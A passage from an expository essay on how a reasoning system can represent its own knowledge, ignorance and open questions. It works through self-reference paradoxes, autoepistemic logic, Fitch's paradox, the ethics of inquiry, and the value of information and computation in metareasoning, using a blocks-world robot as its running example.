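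Bolander's own repair uses a dependency graph, a diagram of which sentences depend on which. An arrow runs from "not p" to p, from "p and q" to each of its parts, from "every x is so-and-so" to each of its instances, and from "I know 'p'" to p. A sentence is self-referential if the arrows lead from it back to itself. "I know that I do not know that the striped block is on the white one" is not self-referential, because its arrows lead in three steps to "The striped block is on the white one" and end there.

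The arrows from the knower sentence go round in a circle. Written out with a variable, S is the sentence "I know no sentence that fits description D", where S is the only sentence that fits D. Slightly simplified, its graph looks like this:

```
   S: "I know no sentence that fits description D."
   ^         |
   |         |  take S as the instance
   |         v
   |   "If S fits description D, I do not know S."
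   |         |
   |         |  take the second part
   |         v
   |   "I do not know S."
   |         |
   |         |  remove "not"
   |         v
   +---- "I know S."
```

The arrows for "not", "and" and "every" always lead to a sentence with fewer of these words, so a path of only these arrows must end. A circle therefore needs at least one arrow from "I know 'p'" to p, which can lead to a sentence with more of these words. Bolander proves that a circle also needs a sentence in which K applies to a variable. No path from a regular sentence reaches such a sentence, which is why regular sentences are safe.

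Bolander lets the robot use variables but guards them, restricting which sentences they cover. N, the robot's claim to know no sentence about the striped block, is on a circle because N is a sentence about the striped block. Bolander replaces it with "I know no bare fact about the striped block." A bare fact is a simple sentence without a K, such as "the striped block is on the floor", or the negation of one. The new sentence contains a K, so it does not cover itself. Excluding only sentences with a K would leave the claim false, because the robot knows by logic alone that the striped block is either on the floor or not on the floor. If the robot's logic deals with identity, the claim must also exclude "the striped block is the striped block", which is a bare fact the robot knows.

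Bolander's main theorem covers every sentence in which a guard limits the variable to regular sentences. Montague's assumptions, Thomason's, perfect introspection and even Tarski's condition are all consistent if applied only to these guarded sentences. But Bolander concludes too much from this. In the situation the proof describes, the system knows every truth that a guarded sentence can express. The robot therefore knows where the striped block is, so "I know no bare fact about the striped block" is false. The theorem shows only that the assumptions can apply to this sentence without contradiction. A separate proof is needed to show that the robot can also believe the sentence. Under Tarski's condition it cannot, because a robot that knows every such truth is not ignorant about the block.

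Guards also limit what the robot can assume about itself. It can reason with "I have no contradictory beliefs among the regular sentences", but not with the unrestricted "I have no contradictory beliefs." If the guards allow a somewhat wider class of sentences, the contradictions return. Bolander also cites a 1992 result by Vann McGee, which implies that no program can list the axioms of a largest possible consistent set, so there is no best restriction for an engineer to look for. A ban on circles also excludes more than it has to, because "This sentence is true" has the same graph as the liar sentence but does not lead to a contradiction.

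### Separating belief from knowledge

Montague's proof needs a single notion that applies only to true sentences and applies to every sentence the system proves. Perlis splits these two properties between knowledge and belief. The system believes whatever it can prove, and it knows whatever it believes that is also true. Proving S therefore guarantees that the system believes S, but not that it knows S. Perlis combines these definitions with a weakened form of Tarski's condition and proves that the resulting theory is consistent.

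The system now cannot prove in general that its beliefs are true, a limit that Löb's theorem makes precise. Perlis's theorem also does not guarantee that when the system doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't. The system can prove that it either knows or does not know that the cat is on the mat, and that it knows this about itself. It cannot do the same for a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence." The definition of belief also refers to a fixed list of axioms. If somebody tells the robot where the striped block is and the robot adds this as an axiom, the definition still describes what the robot could prove before adding it.

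### Beliefs with dates

Perlis thinks the deeper mistake is to treat a reasoner as believing all its conclusions at once. In practice, a system looks back at the beliefs it had a moment ago and then adds to them. Some beliefs should survive the additions, such as a general belief about how the system draws conclusions. But a robot should drop the belief "I do not believe that the striped block is on the floor" as soon as it comes to believe that the block is on the floor.

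Active logic, which Perlis and colleagues developed, builds this into the reasoning. Each inference takes one time step, and the system records what it believed at each step. The robot's N becomes "At step 5, I knew no sentence about the striped block." The robot adds this at step 6, and it stays true. A dated version of the knower sentence, "I do not know this sentence at step 5", is just as harmless, because the robot can prove it and know it at step 6.

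Dates don't help with "I do not know this sentence at any step." If the robot works through the argument and accepts this sentence at step 20, it has either a false belief or a contradiction. A robot that uses an active logic can detect that two of its beliefs conflict and withdraw them, so the contradiction does not lead it to infer arbitrary claims, such as that the floor is made of cheese. But its designers give up the guarantee that its beliefs are consistent at every moment. They also give up Consequence, since the robot believes only what it has had time to infer. Real robots arguably have both limitations anyway.

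### Changing the logic

The remaining repairs keep the sentence S and change the rules of reasoning. Kripke's theory of truth allows sentences to be true, false or undefined, and builds up the truth predicate in stages. At the first stage, the position of the striped block settles whether "the striped block is on the floor" is true. The next stage settles whether "'The striped block is on the floor' is true" is true, and so on. The liar sentence remains undefined at every stage, and a similar construction for knowledge can leave S undefined.

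The levels remain as stages of the construction, so nobody has to mark them in the language. Nixon's and Jones's statements can both get a truth value as long as the facts about their other statements determine it. Some ordinary logic no longer holds, however. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, "p or q" is undefined if both p and q are undefined. "S or not S" is therefore undefined if S is undefined, although classical logic counts every sentence of this form as true.

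Graham Priest instead accepts that some sentences, including the liar sentence, are both true and false. A robot that reasons this way could know S and not know S without ill effects elsewhere, provided its logic blocks the inference to the conclusion that the floor is made of cheese. But that inference uses the step from "p or q" and "not p" to q, which the robot also needs for ordinary reasoning. If the striped block is on the floor or on the white block, and it is not on the floor, the robot needs this step to conclude that it is on the white block. The step is not valid in every case in Priest's logic, so the robot would need some other reason to rely on it when reasoning about blocks.

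### Are operators really safer?

Montague's theorem persuaded many researchers in artificial intelligence to prefer operators to predicates. Perlis argues that the comparison was unfair, because the languages with predicates could express more. People often talk about the words they use. For example, a listener puzzled by "Mr Smith is here" might reply that "John is here" would have been clearer. To follow this, a robot has to represent a sentence, replace one expression in it with another, and consider the result. Perlis thinks any serious language for everyday reasoning must allow this.

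Perlis therefore starts with an operator logic for knowledge and adds a way to replace expressions and a truth predicate whose axioms are weak enough to be consistent on their own. The operator K still cannot apply to a variable, but the truth predicate can. The robot can now write K True(x), or "I know that x is true", which works like a knowledge predicate. Perlis then uses replacement to construct a sentence R equivalent to ¬K True("R"). The axioms for truth make True("R") equivalent to R, so R is equivalent to ¬K R. This is the knower sentence, and the contradiction follows as before.

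Perlis also proves that trouble can arise without any quotation marks. Let Sub(P, Q, A) assert the result of taking the sentence P and replacing every occurrence of A in it, except the last, with Q. Then choose any simple sentence P and consider this one:

Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

The sentence to be altered is ¬Sub(P, P, P), which contains P three times. Replacing the first two with ¬Sub(P, P, P) gives:

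¬Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P)

This is the original sentence with "not" in front, so the original is equivalent to its own negation. However, K does not appear in this proof, so the proof is a reason to limit Sub whatever we think about knowledge. The argument with the truth predicate is therefore the better objection to operators.

The usual operator logics remain consistent despite the objection because the surrounding language is weak. A designer who later adds a truth predicate and a way to edit sentences could make them inconsistent.

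By 2014, Bolander had come to prefer operators, partly because reasoning with them often takes less computation, as he explains in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*. Operators also sort knowledge into levels, starting with knowledge of facts, then knowledge about that knowledge, and so on. Bolander argues that people seem to manage with only a few levels. Children begin to master the second level at about four and the third at seven or eight, and even adults seldom reason beyond the third or at most the fourth. A robot with a similar limit would fail at some puzzles, but Bolander thinks it could still be quite good at introspection and at dealing with others.

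These observations are about nesting, as in "she knows that I know that she knows." Many people believe "Some of my beliefs are false," which needs very little nesting, but an operator that applies only to whole sentences cannot express it, however deeply the operator is nested. Bolander says in the interview that most of the examples in the thesis generalise over beliefs in this way. Bolander later became more interested in how knowledge changes when agents act, and so adopted a simpler operator logic that leaves these examples out.

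The blocks robot could probably manage with two levels, as long as they use predicates. It needs one level for facts about blocks and another for "I know no bare fact about the striped block." But no fixed level is high enough if the robot has to consider whether any of its beliefs, including the one it is forming now, might be false.

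## Representing one's own ignorance and questions

Once the blocks robot can write "I know no bare fact about the striped block", it can record that something is missing, but not what would fill the gap. To record that too, it needs to represent a question. In an influential theory published in 1984, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof treat a question as a way of dividing up possibilities.

Suppose the striped block must be in one of four positions: on the floor, on the white block, on the dotted block or in the user's hand. The question "Where is the striped block?" puts each position in its own group. "Is the striped block on another block?" divides the positions into two groups, the white and dotted blocks (yes) and the floor and the hand (no). Logicians call such a division a partition and its groups cells. Every possibility falls into exactly one cell. According to Ciardelli (2017),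 in *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions*, two possibilities share a cell if the same complete answer is true in both.

An inquiry pairs a question with the information the system has so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes models of conversation from the 1990s that work this way. They contain the set of possibilities that the information leaves open, partitioned into cells. A statement removes possibilities, and a question divides the set further. The question is settled when all the remaining possibilities lie in one cell.

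| What the robot has learned so far | Positions left | "Where is it?" | "Is it on another block?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Floor, white, dotted, hand | Open | Open |
| It is not in the user's hand | Floor, white, dotted | Open | Open |
| It is not on the floor either | White, dotted | Open | Closed (yes) |
| It is not on the dotted block either | White | Closed (on the white block) | Closed (yes) |

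The robot may close a question with the wrong answer, for example if the camera mistook the white block for the dotted one. It may also have started with the wrong possibilities. If the user has thrown the striped block out of the window, a careful search will eliminate all four positions and show that the robot was wrong to assume the block was in one of them. Philosophers call such an assumption a presupposition of the question. If the user says "I threw it away", that corrects the presupposition, but most theorists don't count it as an answer.

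Some questions can't be represented as a partition. Suppose the robot wants a shelf with room for a block, and knows that exactly two of shelves A, B and C have room. It can stop as soon as it learns that A has room, or that B does, without knowing which other shelf has room. These two answers are both true if A and B are the shelves with room, but the cells of a partition cannot overlap. Ciardelli therefore identifies a question with its resolution conditions, meaning all the bodies of information that would settle it. The stopping rule hardly changes, since the inquiry closes when the robot's information is one of these.

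### Meno's paradox

The robot could list four possible answers before it knew which was right, which does much to solve an old puzzle. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anybody can look for something they don't know, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes in its review of the philosopher Gail Fine's *The Possibility of Inquiry*: people don't inquire into what they know, because they have no need to, and they can't inquire into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

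Fine explains in 3:AM's *All You Wanted to Know About Plato on Meno's Paradox* that understanding a claim is enough for us to investigate whether it is true, even if we don't know or believe that it is. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's summary of Fine's book, she agrees with Meno that nobody can inquire into something about which their mind is a complete blank, but thinks true beliefs that fall short of knowledge are enough to start from. In Plato's dialogue, a slave who cannot solve a geometry problem makes progress by using his many true beliefs about geometry.

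We can also use a description to pick out what we are looking for. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, gives the example of somebody who wants to telephone Smith. The caller knows that the number to dial is Smith's, but not whether it is 221-1111 or 221-1112. The description "Smith's telephone number" is enough for the caller to plan a search of the telephone book and recognise the answer, which is the number printed next to Smith's name.

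This reply works only if the searcher can check the description. If the book lists three Smiths, or the robot's camera cannot tell stripes from dots, Meno's worry about recognition is justified. A robot that has no information about the striped block also cannot ask about it in particular. It can only ask something more general, such as whether there are any blocks it doesn't know about.

### From a missing entry to known ignorance

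Moore notes that the planning programs of the time often treated as false any statement they could not infer. A robot built like this would conclude that the striped block is not on the floor, not on the white block and not anywhere else. When it cannot infer that the block is in a given position, it should conclude only that it does not know the block is there. Logicians call this step negative introspection, meaning that if a system does not believe p, it believes that it does not believe p.

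Sometimes the stronger conclusion is justified. Moore infers that he has no older brother from two premises: he would know if he had one, and he knows of none. He calls this autoepistemic reasoning, and contrasts it with guessing that he is an eldest son because most graduates of his university are. The guess could be wrong even if the statistic is right, whereas the inference about the brother can be wrong only if a premise is false, for example if his parents have kept a brother secret.

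Even so, new information can overturn the conclusion, because "I know of none" is about everything the speaker believes at the time. Moore compares it to "I am hungry", which can be true in the morning and false after lunch. The two kinds of reasoning are easy to confuse. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue in *Reiter’s Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* that this well-known logic, designed for guesses like the one about the eldest son, actually formalises claims like the one about the older brother.

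Moore's autoepistemic logic makes this reasoning exact. Let Lp mean "I believe p", and let A be the system's premises. T is a set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner could hold on the basis of A if it meets this condition:

T = everything that follows logically from A, together with Lp for each p in T and ¬Lp for each p not in T

Because T appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point equation. We can use it to test a proposed T, but it gives no method for calculating T. In the brother example, let b be "I have an older brother", and let the only premise be b → Lb, or "if I had one, I would believe it."

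- Suppose T does not contain b. Then it contains ¬Lb, and the premise gives ¬b. This T passes the test, and the reasoner concludes that there is no older brother.
- Suppose T contains b. Then it also contains Lb, but neither Lb nor the premise implies b. Nothing supports b, so this T fails.

Other premises allow no T, or more than one. "If I do not believe p, then p is true" allows none, because the premise implies p if T leaves it out, and nothing supports p if T includes it. The reasoner is in the same position as a forecaster facing the contrary machine. "If I believe p, then p is true" allows two sets, one without p and one in which the only support for p is that the reasoner believes it. An athlete might accept this premise about winning a race, and the logic would allow the athlete either to believe they will win or not to believe it.

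This ideal reasoner has perfect introspection, which led to a contradiction in Bolander's theorem. No contradiction arises here because L is an operator, so the knower sentence cannot be written with it.

### When a system cannot tell that it does not know

Negative introspection is hard because T includes what the robot can infer from its stored sentences as well as the sentences themselves. If T contained only stored sentences, the robot could search a finite list, find no entry for p, and write ¬Lp. But suppose the list contains "the striped block is on whatever the ball is on" and "the ball is on the white block." It has no entry for the striped block's position, but the robot can work it out. A robot that checks only the list will ask the user a question it could have answered itself.

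To be sure that it cannot work out the answer, the robot has to establish that no chain of inferences from its list leads to one. No program can do this in general. Suppose the robot's language has variables and its list accurately describes, step by step, how some program runs. If the program stops, the robot can follow the steps and infer "it stops." If the program never stops, that sentence is false, so it does not follow from an accurate description. A test that always determined whether the sentence follows would therefore solve the halting problem.

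A robot that goes through all possible proofs in order will eventually find a proof of p if one exists, but if none exists, the search alone may never show this. The same problem arises when we run a program to see whether it stops.

A weaker language avoids this. Moore's logic has no variables, so a computer can check whether a sentence follows from others by trying every combination of true and false. Thirty basic sentences give more than a billion combinations, but Moore's ideal reasoner has unlimited time and memory. Another option is to limit the inferences. In Kurt Konolige's deduction model of belief, which Moore's report also describes, an agent has a list of initial beliefs and a process that derives some of their consequences, though not necessarily all. If the process always finishes, the agent can establish that it does not believe p. But this shows only that its own process does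 not derive p, and a reasoner that drew more inferences from the same list might still derive it.

### Truths that a system cannot know

So far, the robot has recorded its ignorance by listing questions. It could not instead list the truths it does not know. For example, the robot cannot know the sentence "The striped block is on the white one, and I do not know that it is", even though the sentence may well be true and the user may be able to see that it is. Let p be "the striped block is on the white one", and let K mean "the robot now knows". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the full proof, which begins by supposing that the robot knows the whole sentence, K(p ∧ ¬Kp).

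1. Anybody who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q. So Kp and K¬Kp.
2. Nobody can know something false. From K¬Kp, it follows that ¬Kp.
3. Kp and ¬Kp contradict each other, so the supposition is false.

The proof uses no facts about this particular robot, so better sensors or more memory would not help. Unlike the knower paradox, it doesn't involve self-reference, because p is an ordinary claim about blocks. Robert Nozick rejected the principle in step 1, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other versions of the argument don't use it.

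Who can know the sentence depends on whose knowledge K refers to, and when.

| Meaning of K | Who can know "p, and not Kp" |
|---|---|
| The robot knows now | The robot later, or somebody else |
| The robot knows at some time | Only somebody else |
| Somebody knows at some time | Nobody |

If the user tells the robot at one minute past ten where the block has been all morning, the robot can record, "At ten the striped block was on the white one, and I did not know it." Somebody else can know both of these facts at ten. Similarly, a person watching a card game may see that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it.

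In 1963 Frederic Fitch published the result for the widest meaning of K. An anonymous referee, later identified as the logician Alonzo Church, had given him the proof in 1945. If there is any truth p that nobody ever knows, then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is a truth that nobody could know. So if every truth could be known, every truth would in fact be known at some time. This is a problem for philosophers who hold that we could in principle find out every truth.

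Dorothy Edgington replies on their behalf that someone in a different possible situation could know what is true in ours. Timothy Williamson objects that it is unclear how a thinker in a situation that never happened could have ours in mind. Philosophers have not settled this argument, but the robot's case doesn't depend on it, since the argument is about what anyone could ever know.

The version for belief is known as Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It is strange to assert "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining", although people often don't believe it is raining when it is. Saying the same of someone else, "It is raining, but he does not believe it", is ordinary. A system can believe the first-person sentence, since beliefs can be false, but doing so includes believing that it is raining, which makes the second half of the sentence false.

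A system therefore has to record what it does not yet know without recording the answer. The robot can know that the striped block is in one of four positions and that it does not know which. If it adds the correct position to this record and knows that the position is correct, it is no longer ignorant of where the block is.

### Questions that change their own answers

The partition model assumes that the true answer stays the same during the inquiry. This is reasonable for a question about a block that nobody moves, but the answers to some questions about oneself can change while one is asking.

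The robot can easily answer "Am I still investigating this?" by checking its list of tasks if "this" refers to the position of the striped block. Suppose instead that "this" refers to the question itself. While the question is open, the true answer is "yes". But the robot stops investigating once it accepts either answer, which makes "yes" false and "no" true. Putting a date on the answer avoids the problem, as it does in active logic.

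A person who asks "Which topic have I never considered?" cannot give a true answer, although many exist. Naming the bus timetables of Lima, for example, requires considering them. Someone else could know that the person had never considered them. A program could also compare a log of everything it has processed with the index of an encyclopedia and print the first heading missing from the log. That heading is a correct answer only if printing it doesn't count as considering it. The program can avoid this problem by answering which topics it had not considered before today.

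Asking a question can also change its answer without making it unanswerable. Asking "How many questions have I asked, including this one?" adds one to the total, but if I have already asked nine, the answer "ten" is correct and stays correct.

We can test whether a system can settle a question by checking whether each possible answer would still be true once the system had accepted it. Sometimes no answer passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses the medieval philosopher John Buridan's sentence "You do not believe this sentence." If you believe it, it is false, and if you don't, it is true. An outsider who keeps track of your opinions can work out whether the sentence is true, but you cannot use the same information.

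An answer may also come true only because someone announces it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a forecaster warns that a midnight tsunami will kill people on the shore. Sightseers come to watch the wave because of the warning, and some drown.

### Whether an inquirer must leave the question open

The answer to "Am I still investigating this?" depended on the assumption that settling a question ends the inquiry into it. Friedman defends a similar rule, that we ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. The rule allows belief in a partial answer. If I want to know who in a café is drinking tea, I can believe that the person at the corner table is and still check everyone else. The rule doesn't specify whether someone who breaks it should give up the belief or the inquiry.

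Friedman accepts that people sometimes wonder about a question whose answer they know, but regards this as incoherent, like believing both p and not-p. Somebody who knows where their keys are but cannot recall it for a moment may wonder where they are. A robot makes a similar mistake if it asks the user where the striped block is when it has already stored that block under another name.

As evidence, Friedman points out that it sounds bad to say "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor." This resembles Moore's paradox, except that it still sounds wrong in the third person. If we are told that John thinks everybody is going home after work and that he is wondering where everybody is going after work, John sounds confused. So the problem seems to be in holding the two attitudes together, not just in how people talk about themselves.

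One objection is that people double-check things they believe. A pilot who believes that the fuel tank is full may look at the gauge again before take-off. Friedman replies that a fully rational pilot would first drop the belief and then reopen the question. Friedman's rule also allows the pilot to look for evidence to convince a doubtful colleague, because the pilot is then not trying to find out whether the tank is full. The first reply does not seem to describe real pilots, who might well say throughout the check that they believe the tank is full. But the rule is about what an ideal inquirer would do, so the behaviour of real pilots need not refute it.

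*Inquiry beyond knowledge* (Beddor 2024) raises a deeper objection. If we can know something without being absolutely certain of it, we may still gain from inquiring further. Beddor concludes that inquiry aims to make our degrees of confidence as good as possible, not to produce knowledge. The partition model has a similar difficulty, because it removes possibilities completely. A robot whose camera is right 99 times out of 100 can never completely remove any of them, so its question either never closes or closes while another look could still improve the robot's confidence.

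Friedman can reply that being highly confident is different from believing. People who hold lottery tickets may be almost sure they will lose, but they keep their tickets until the draw because the question is still open for them. The pilot at the gauge might likewise be very confident without believing outright that the tank is full. But then a careful pilot loses the belief, and with it the knowledge, simply by deciding to check. Friedman accepts something close to this where a mistake would be very serious. On this view, a surgeon who ought to recheck the details of an operation ought not to believe yet that they are correct. Anyone who thinks a surgeon can know the details and still have a duty to check them will side with Beddor.

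*Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions* (2019) objects to Friedman's related claim that anyone who is agnostic about a question has an inquiring attitude towards it. Its counterexample is someone who decides not to inquire into a question because they think the available evidence is too weak to answer it. This seems right. For example, I have no opinion on whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, and I am not trying to find out.

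A system therefore needs to record separately whether its information settles a question and whether it is still trying to answer that question. Friedman's rule prohibits only one of the four combinations, which is still trying to answer a settled question. If the question is unsettled, the system may keep trying or give up, depending on how valuable an answer would be and how hard it would be to find.

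## Choosing what to find out and when to stop

A system can estimate how valuable an answer would be and how hard it would be to find, and compare the two. Suppose the blocks robot has to report where the striped block is and has narrowed its position down to the white block, with probability 0.6, or the floor, with probability 0.4. A correct report earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. The robot can guess now, or it can first ask the user, who is sure to know, but it loses 1 point for interrupting.

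If the robot guesses, it should guess the white block, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If it asks, its report is sure to be correct, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points. Asking therefore gains 3 points. "Ask the user" is now on the same list as "report the white block" and "report the floor", and the robot can compare all three in the same units. The general formula is:

value of asking = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

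The average weights each possible answer by the probability the system assigns to it. Here the formula gives 10 − 6 − 1 = 3.

Information that cannot improve the choice has no value in this formula. Suppose the user is out and the robot has only a camera that is right 60% of the time. If the camera shows the block on the white one, the robot will report that, as it would have done anyway. If the camera shows the block on the floor, this evidence exactly cancels the robot's earlier leaning, so the two positions become equally probable. Reporting the floor is no better than reporting the white block, so a single look is worth nothing. If the camera is right 80% of the time, the robot does best to report whatever it shows, which is worth 8 points, or 2 more than guessing.

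Which of two questions is worth asking can depend on something that neither is about. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with three options. Option A pays either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B pays either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. Option C pays a known amount. For a fee of 0.2, the chooser can find out what A pays or what B pays.

If C yields 0, the chooser should ask about A. Half the time A turns out to yield 1.5, which beats B's average of 1, so the answer is worth 0.25 before the fee. Asking about B is worth nothing, because even at its worst B beats both C and A's average. If C yields 1, the chooser should ask about B first, because C is now a better choice than B at its worst. The answer about B is then worth 0.375, while the answer about A is still worth 0.25. So a system can't give each question a fixed score and ask the one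 with the highest.

If asking a question uses no resources, the formula never gives it a negative value, because the system can always ignore the answer. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument back to Hosiasson's work of 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, objects that the conclusion is false unless we add the proof's presuppositions, one of which is that learning the answer changes nothing except the choice. For example, a reader halfway through a detective novel may reasonably refuse to hear who did it, because knowing would spoil the rest of the book.

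To use the formula, the robot also needs a representation of its own future beliefs. Icard (2014) notes in *The Algorithmic Mind* that this requires much more of a system than having beliefs that change. The robot only has to know how probable each conclusion is. With the better camera, there is a 56% chance that its confidence in the white block will rise from 0.6 to about 0.86, and a 44% chance that it will fall to about 0.27. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 0.6, the robot's present confidence. If the average were higher, the robot would already have reason to be more confident.

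### The value of a computation

A system can also lack an answer that follows from what it already knows. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) begins with a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory requires this person to act on everything that follows from what they know, and so to compute the digit, even if computing it would cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

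In one of Lipman's examples, an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so it has all the information it needs, but it still doesn't know which choice is better. Lipman treats the agent as uncertain about whether the number is prime, although one of the two possibilities is logically impossible, and treats computation as a way of ruling out the impossible one.

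We can then calculate what the computation is worth. If somebody picked the number at random, the chance that it is prime is about 1 in 1,150, so the agent should take the prize. Testing the number would save the agent $100 if it is prime, so the test is worth about nine cents. The agent should run the test if it costs less than that, as it would on a fast computer but not with a pencil.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of this kind for computer programs around 1990. They called it rational metareasoning, meaning reasoning about what reasoning to do next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the system's decision if it performs that computation and then continues in the best possible way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved.

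The words "continues in the best possible way" matter because a look can be valuable for what it may lead to. Suppose each look with the poor camera loses the system 0.1 points and the errors are independent. One look on its own is worth nothing, but there is a 48% chance that it will show the floor and leave the two positions equally probable. A second look would then raise the chance of a correct report from 0.5 to 0.6, which is worth 1 point, or 0.9 after the deduction. The first look is therefore worth at least 0.48 × 0.9 − 0.1, or about 0.33 points. The same mathematics applies to a noisy computation.

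Hay and colleagues describe the whole problem as a sequence of choices. At each point the system can perform any available computation, at a cost c, or stop and take the action that looks best. If N is the number of computations it performs before stopping, a policy for making these choices is worth:

average of (value of the action that looks best at the end − c × N)

They prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. Perfect information would raise the value of the robot's report from 6 to 10 points. Each look subtracts 0.1 points, so the best policy takes at most 40 looks on average.

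On a particular occasion the robot could take many more looks. A look that shows the floor and a look that shows the white block cancel each other, leaving the robot with the same beliefs as before. If a look was worth taking then, it is worth taking again, because the robot cannot recover the points it has already spent. An unlucky robot could follow the best policy and still spend more than the 4 points that certainty would have been worth. Very long runs are extremely unlikely, and Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy eventually stops with probability one.

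Thinking about an action also differs from trying it. Many programs that play the board game Go have chosen which moves to simulate with rules designed for slot machines, where every try wins or loses real money. Those rules avoid options that look poor. But a simulated blunder doesn't lose the game, and a poor-looking move is worth examining if it might turn out to be the best. The slot-machine rules also include no way to decide when to stop, because they assume the player goes on forever. Hay and colleagues instead derived rules from the value of computation, and these performed better in Go.

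### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the robot has five kinds of look to choose from, there are nearly ten million possible sequences of ten looks, and comparing them could take far more work than looking. The robot might do better to decide first how carefully to compare them. But it could make that decision more or less carefully too, and so on without end. Icard quotes a version of this argument that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle published in 1949. If acting intelligently always required the agent to reflect first on how to act, then reflecting intelligently would require reflecting first on how to reflect, and nobody could begin.

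Good proposed redefining rationality. "Type II" rationality maximises expected value after deducting for the resources used in deliberation, so it doesn't require anyone to compute a digit of π for a small prize. But in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian say Good seems to have meant that an agent should find the best deliberation for each decision. Finding it may be harder than solving the original problem, and the definition doesn't count the resources used in that search. The procedure Good actually suggested for chess was fairly simple and far from optimal.

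A cruder method is to value each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this one-step assumption in a program for the board game Othello. They showed that the assumption is not true in general, but their program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs judged positions the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined far fewer of them. According to Icard, it was thirteen times as efficient.

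Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule calls for another computation only when the best policy does too, so a system that follows the rule never computes for too long. It can stop too early, as it would with the poor camera, whose first look is worth taking only because there may be a second.

Programs like the Othello player estimate the value of a computation from a few easily detected features and past experience. Icard points out that these estimates often don't fit together as probabilities should. The programs still play better with them, and a limited agent may do better with a simple, inaccurate model of its own reasoning than with an accurate but slow one.

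These approximations reduce the computation that metareasoning needs, but they don't remove the regress, since somebody still has to choose the approximation. Russell and Subramanian propose looking for the best program for the machine and its surroundings, rather than the best deliberation for each decision. They call a machine that runs such a program bounded-optimal. The program may contain a crude rule for when to stop deliberating, and the machine never has to work out whether that rule is justified. Its designer chooses the rule once, and the machine may then use it in millions of decisions.

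Icard suggests that people have something similar, a monitor that takes little computation and repeatedly makes a single choice between thinking and acting. A driver about to reach a fork in the road should not deliberate about which route to take, or about whether to deliberate. The monitor works like a reflex, so the agent doesn't have to deliberate about whether to consult it. If the result is "think", the agent can think about anything, including how best to think about the problem, and then the monitor runs again. The agent can reason about its own reasoning at as many levels as it likes, but it doesn't need to do so in order to start.

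Simple rules of this kind can work very well. Icard cites a program that picks one of three methods for sorting a list by looking only at the list's length. It was faster than any of the three methods used alone. But the rule would be useless for any other task, and the program could not improve it if told that one of the methods had become slower.

It is also somewhat unclear what "best policy" means for an agent that doesn't know which policy is best. Someone entering a maze for the first time is physically able to take the best route, straight to the exit, but telling them to take it is no use because they don't know the way. Icard argues that designers can use the best route as their standard, as can someone looking back on a decision to learn from it, but advice to an agent who is still deliberating should include only steps the agent knows how to carry out. This seems right, and it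 means the theory can be correct about what an agent should have done even if it was no help at the time.

### Where the regress closes

Lipman takes the regress more literally than the others do. He starts with a list of the actions open to an agent. The agent may be unsure which is best, so he adds every procedure it could use to find out, such as doing a calculation or running a program. The agent may also be unsure about these procedures, for example because it doesn't know how long they take, so he adds every procedure for resolving that uncertainty, and so on. The regress closes if the list reaches a fixed point, meaning that it already contains every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about its items.

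Going through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is not always enough. A procedure that uses a computation from the first list, then one from the second, then one from the third, and so on, is not on any of the lists. It becomes available only when we combine them all, and the agent may be uncertain about it too. Lipman therefore treats the combined list as a new starting point and keeps going, in what mathematicians call a transfinite sequence. He proves that the list eventually stops growing.

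The ordinary infinite series is enough if the number of steps is limited and each computation both has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty. A robot with finite memory and a deadline arguably meets these conditions.

The proof needs to restrict what a single computation can reveal. If every yes-or-no question about a set of possibilities counted as a computation, no fixed point would exist. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that a set always has more subsets than members, so there would be more such questions than possibilities. The possibilities could then never represent all the agent's uncertainty about the procedures for answering those questions.

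A theorist uses these steps to try to describe the agent's options completely; the agent itself doesn't go through them. Lipman argues that once the description is complete, we can assume the agent picks the option it thinks is best, because it has nothing left to consult. It may still be badly wrong. The proof also doesn't provide a way to construct the final list. So it answers the objection that it is inconsistent to describe a limited agent as choosing the best way to decide, but it doesn't help the agent choose well.

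Lipman adds that even at the fixed point, no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself. An agent can use one procedure to investigate another, but it always acts with some uncertainty left.

### Robots that experiment on their own bodies

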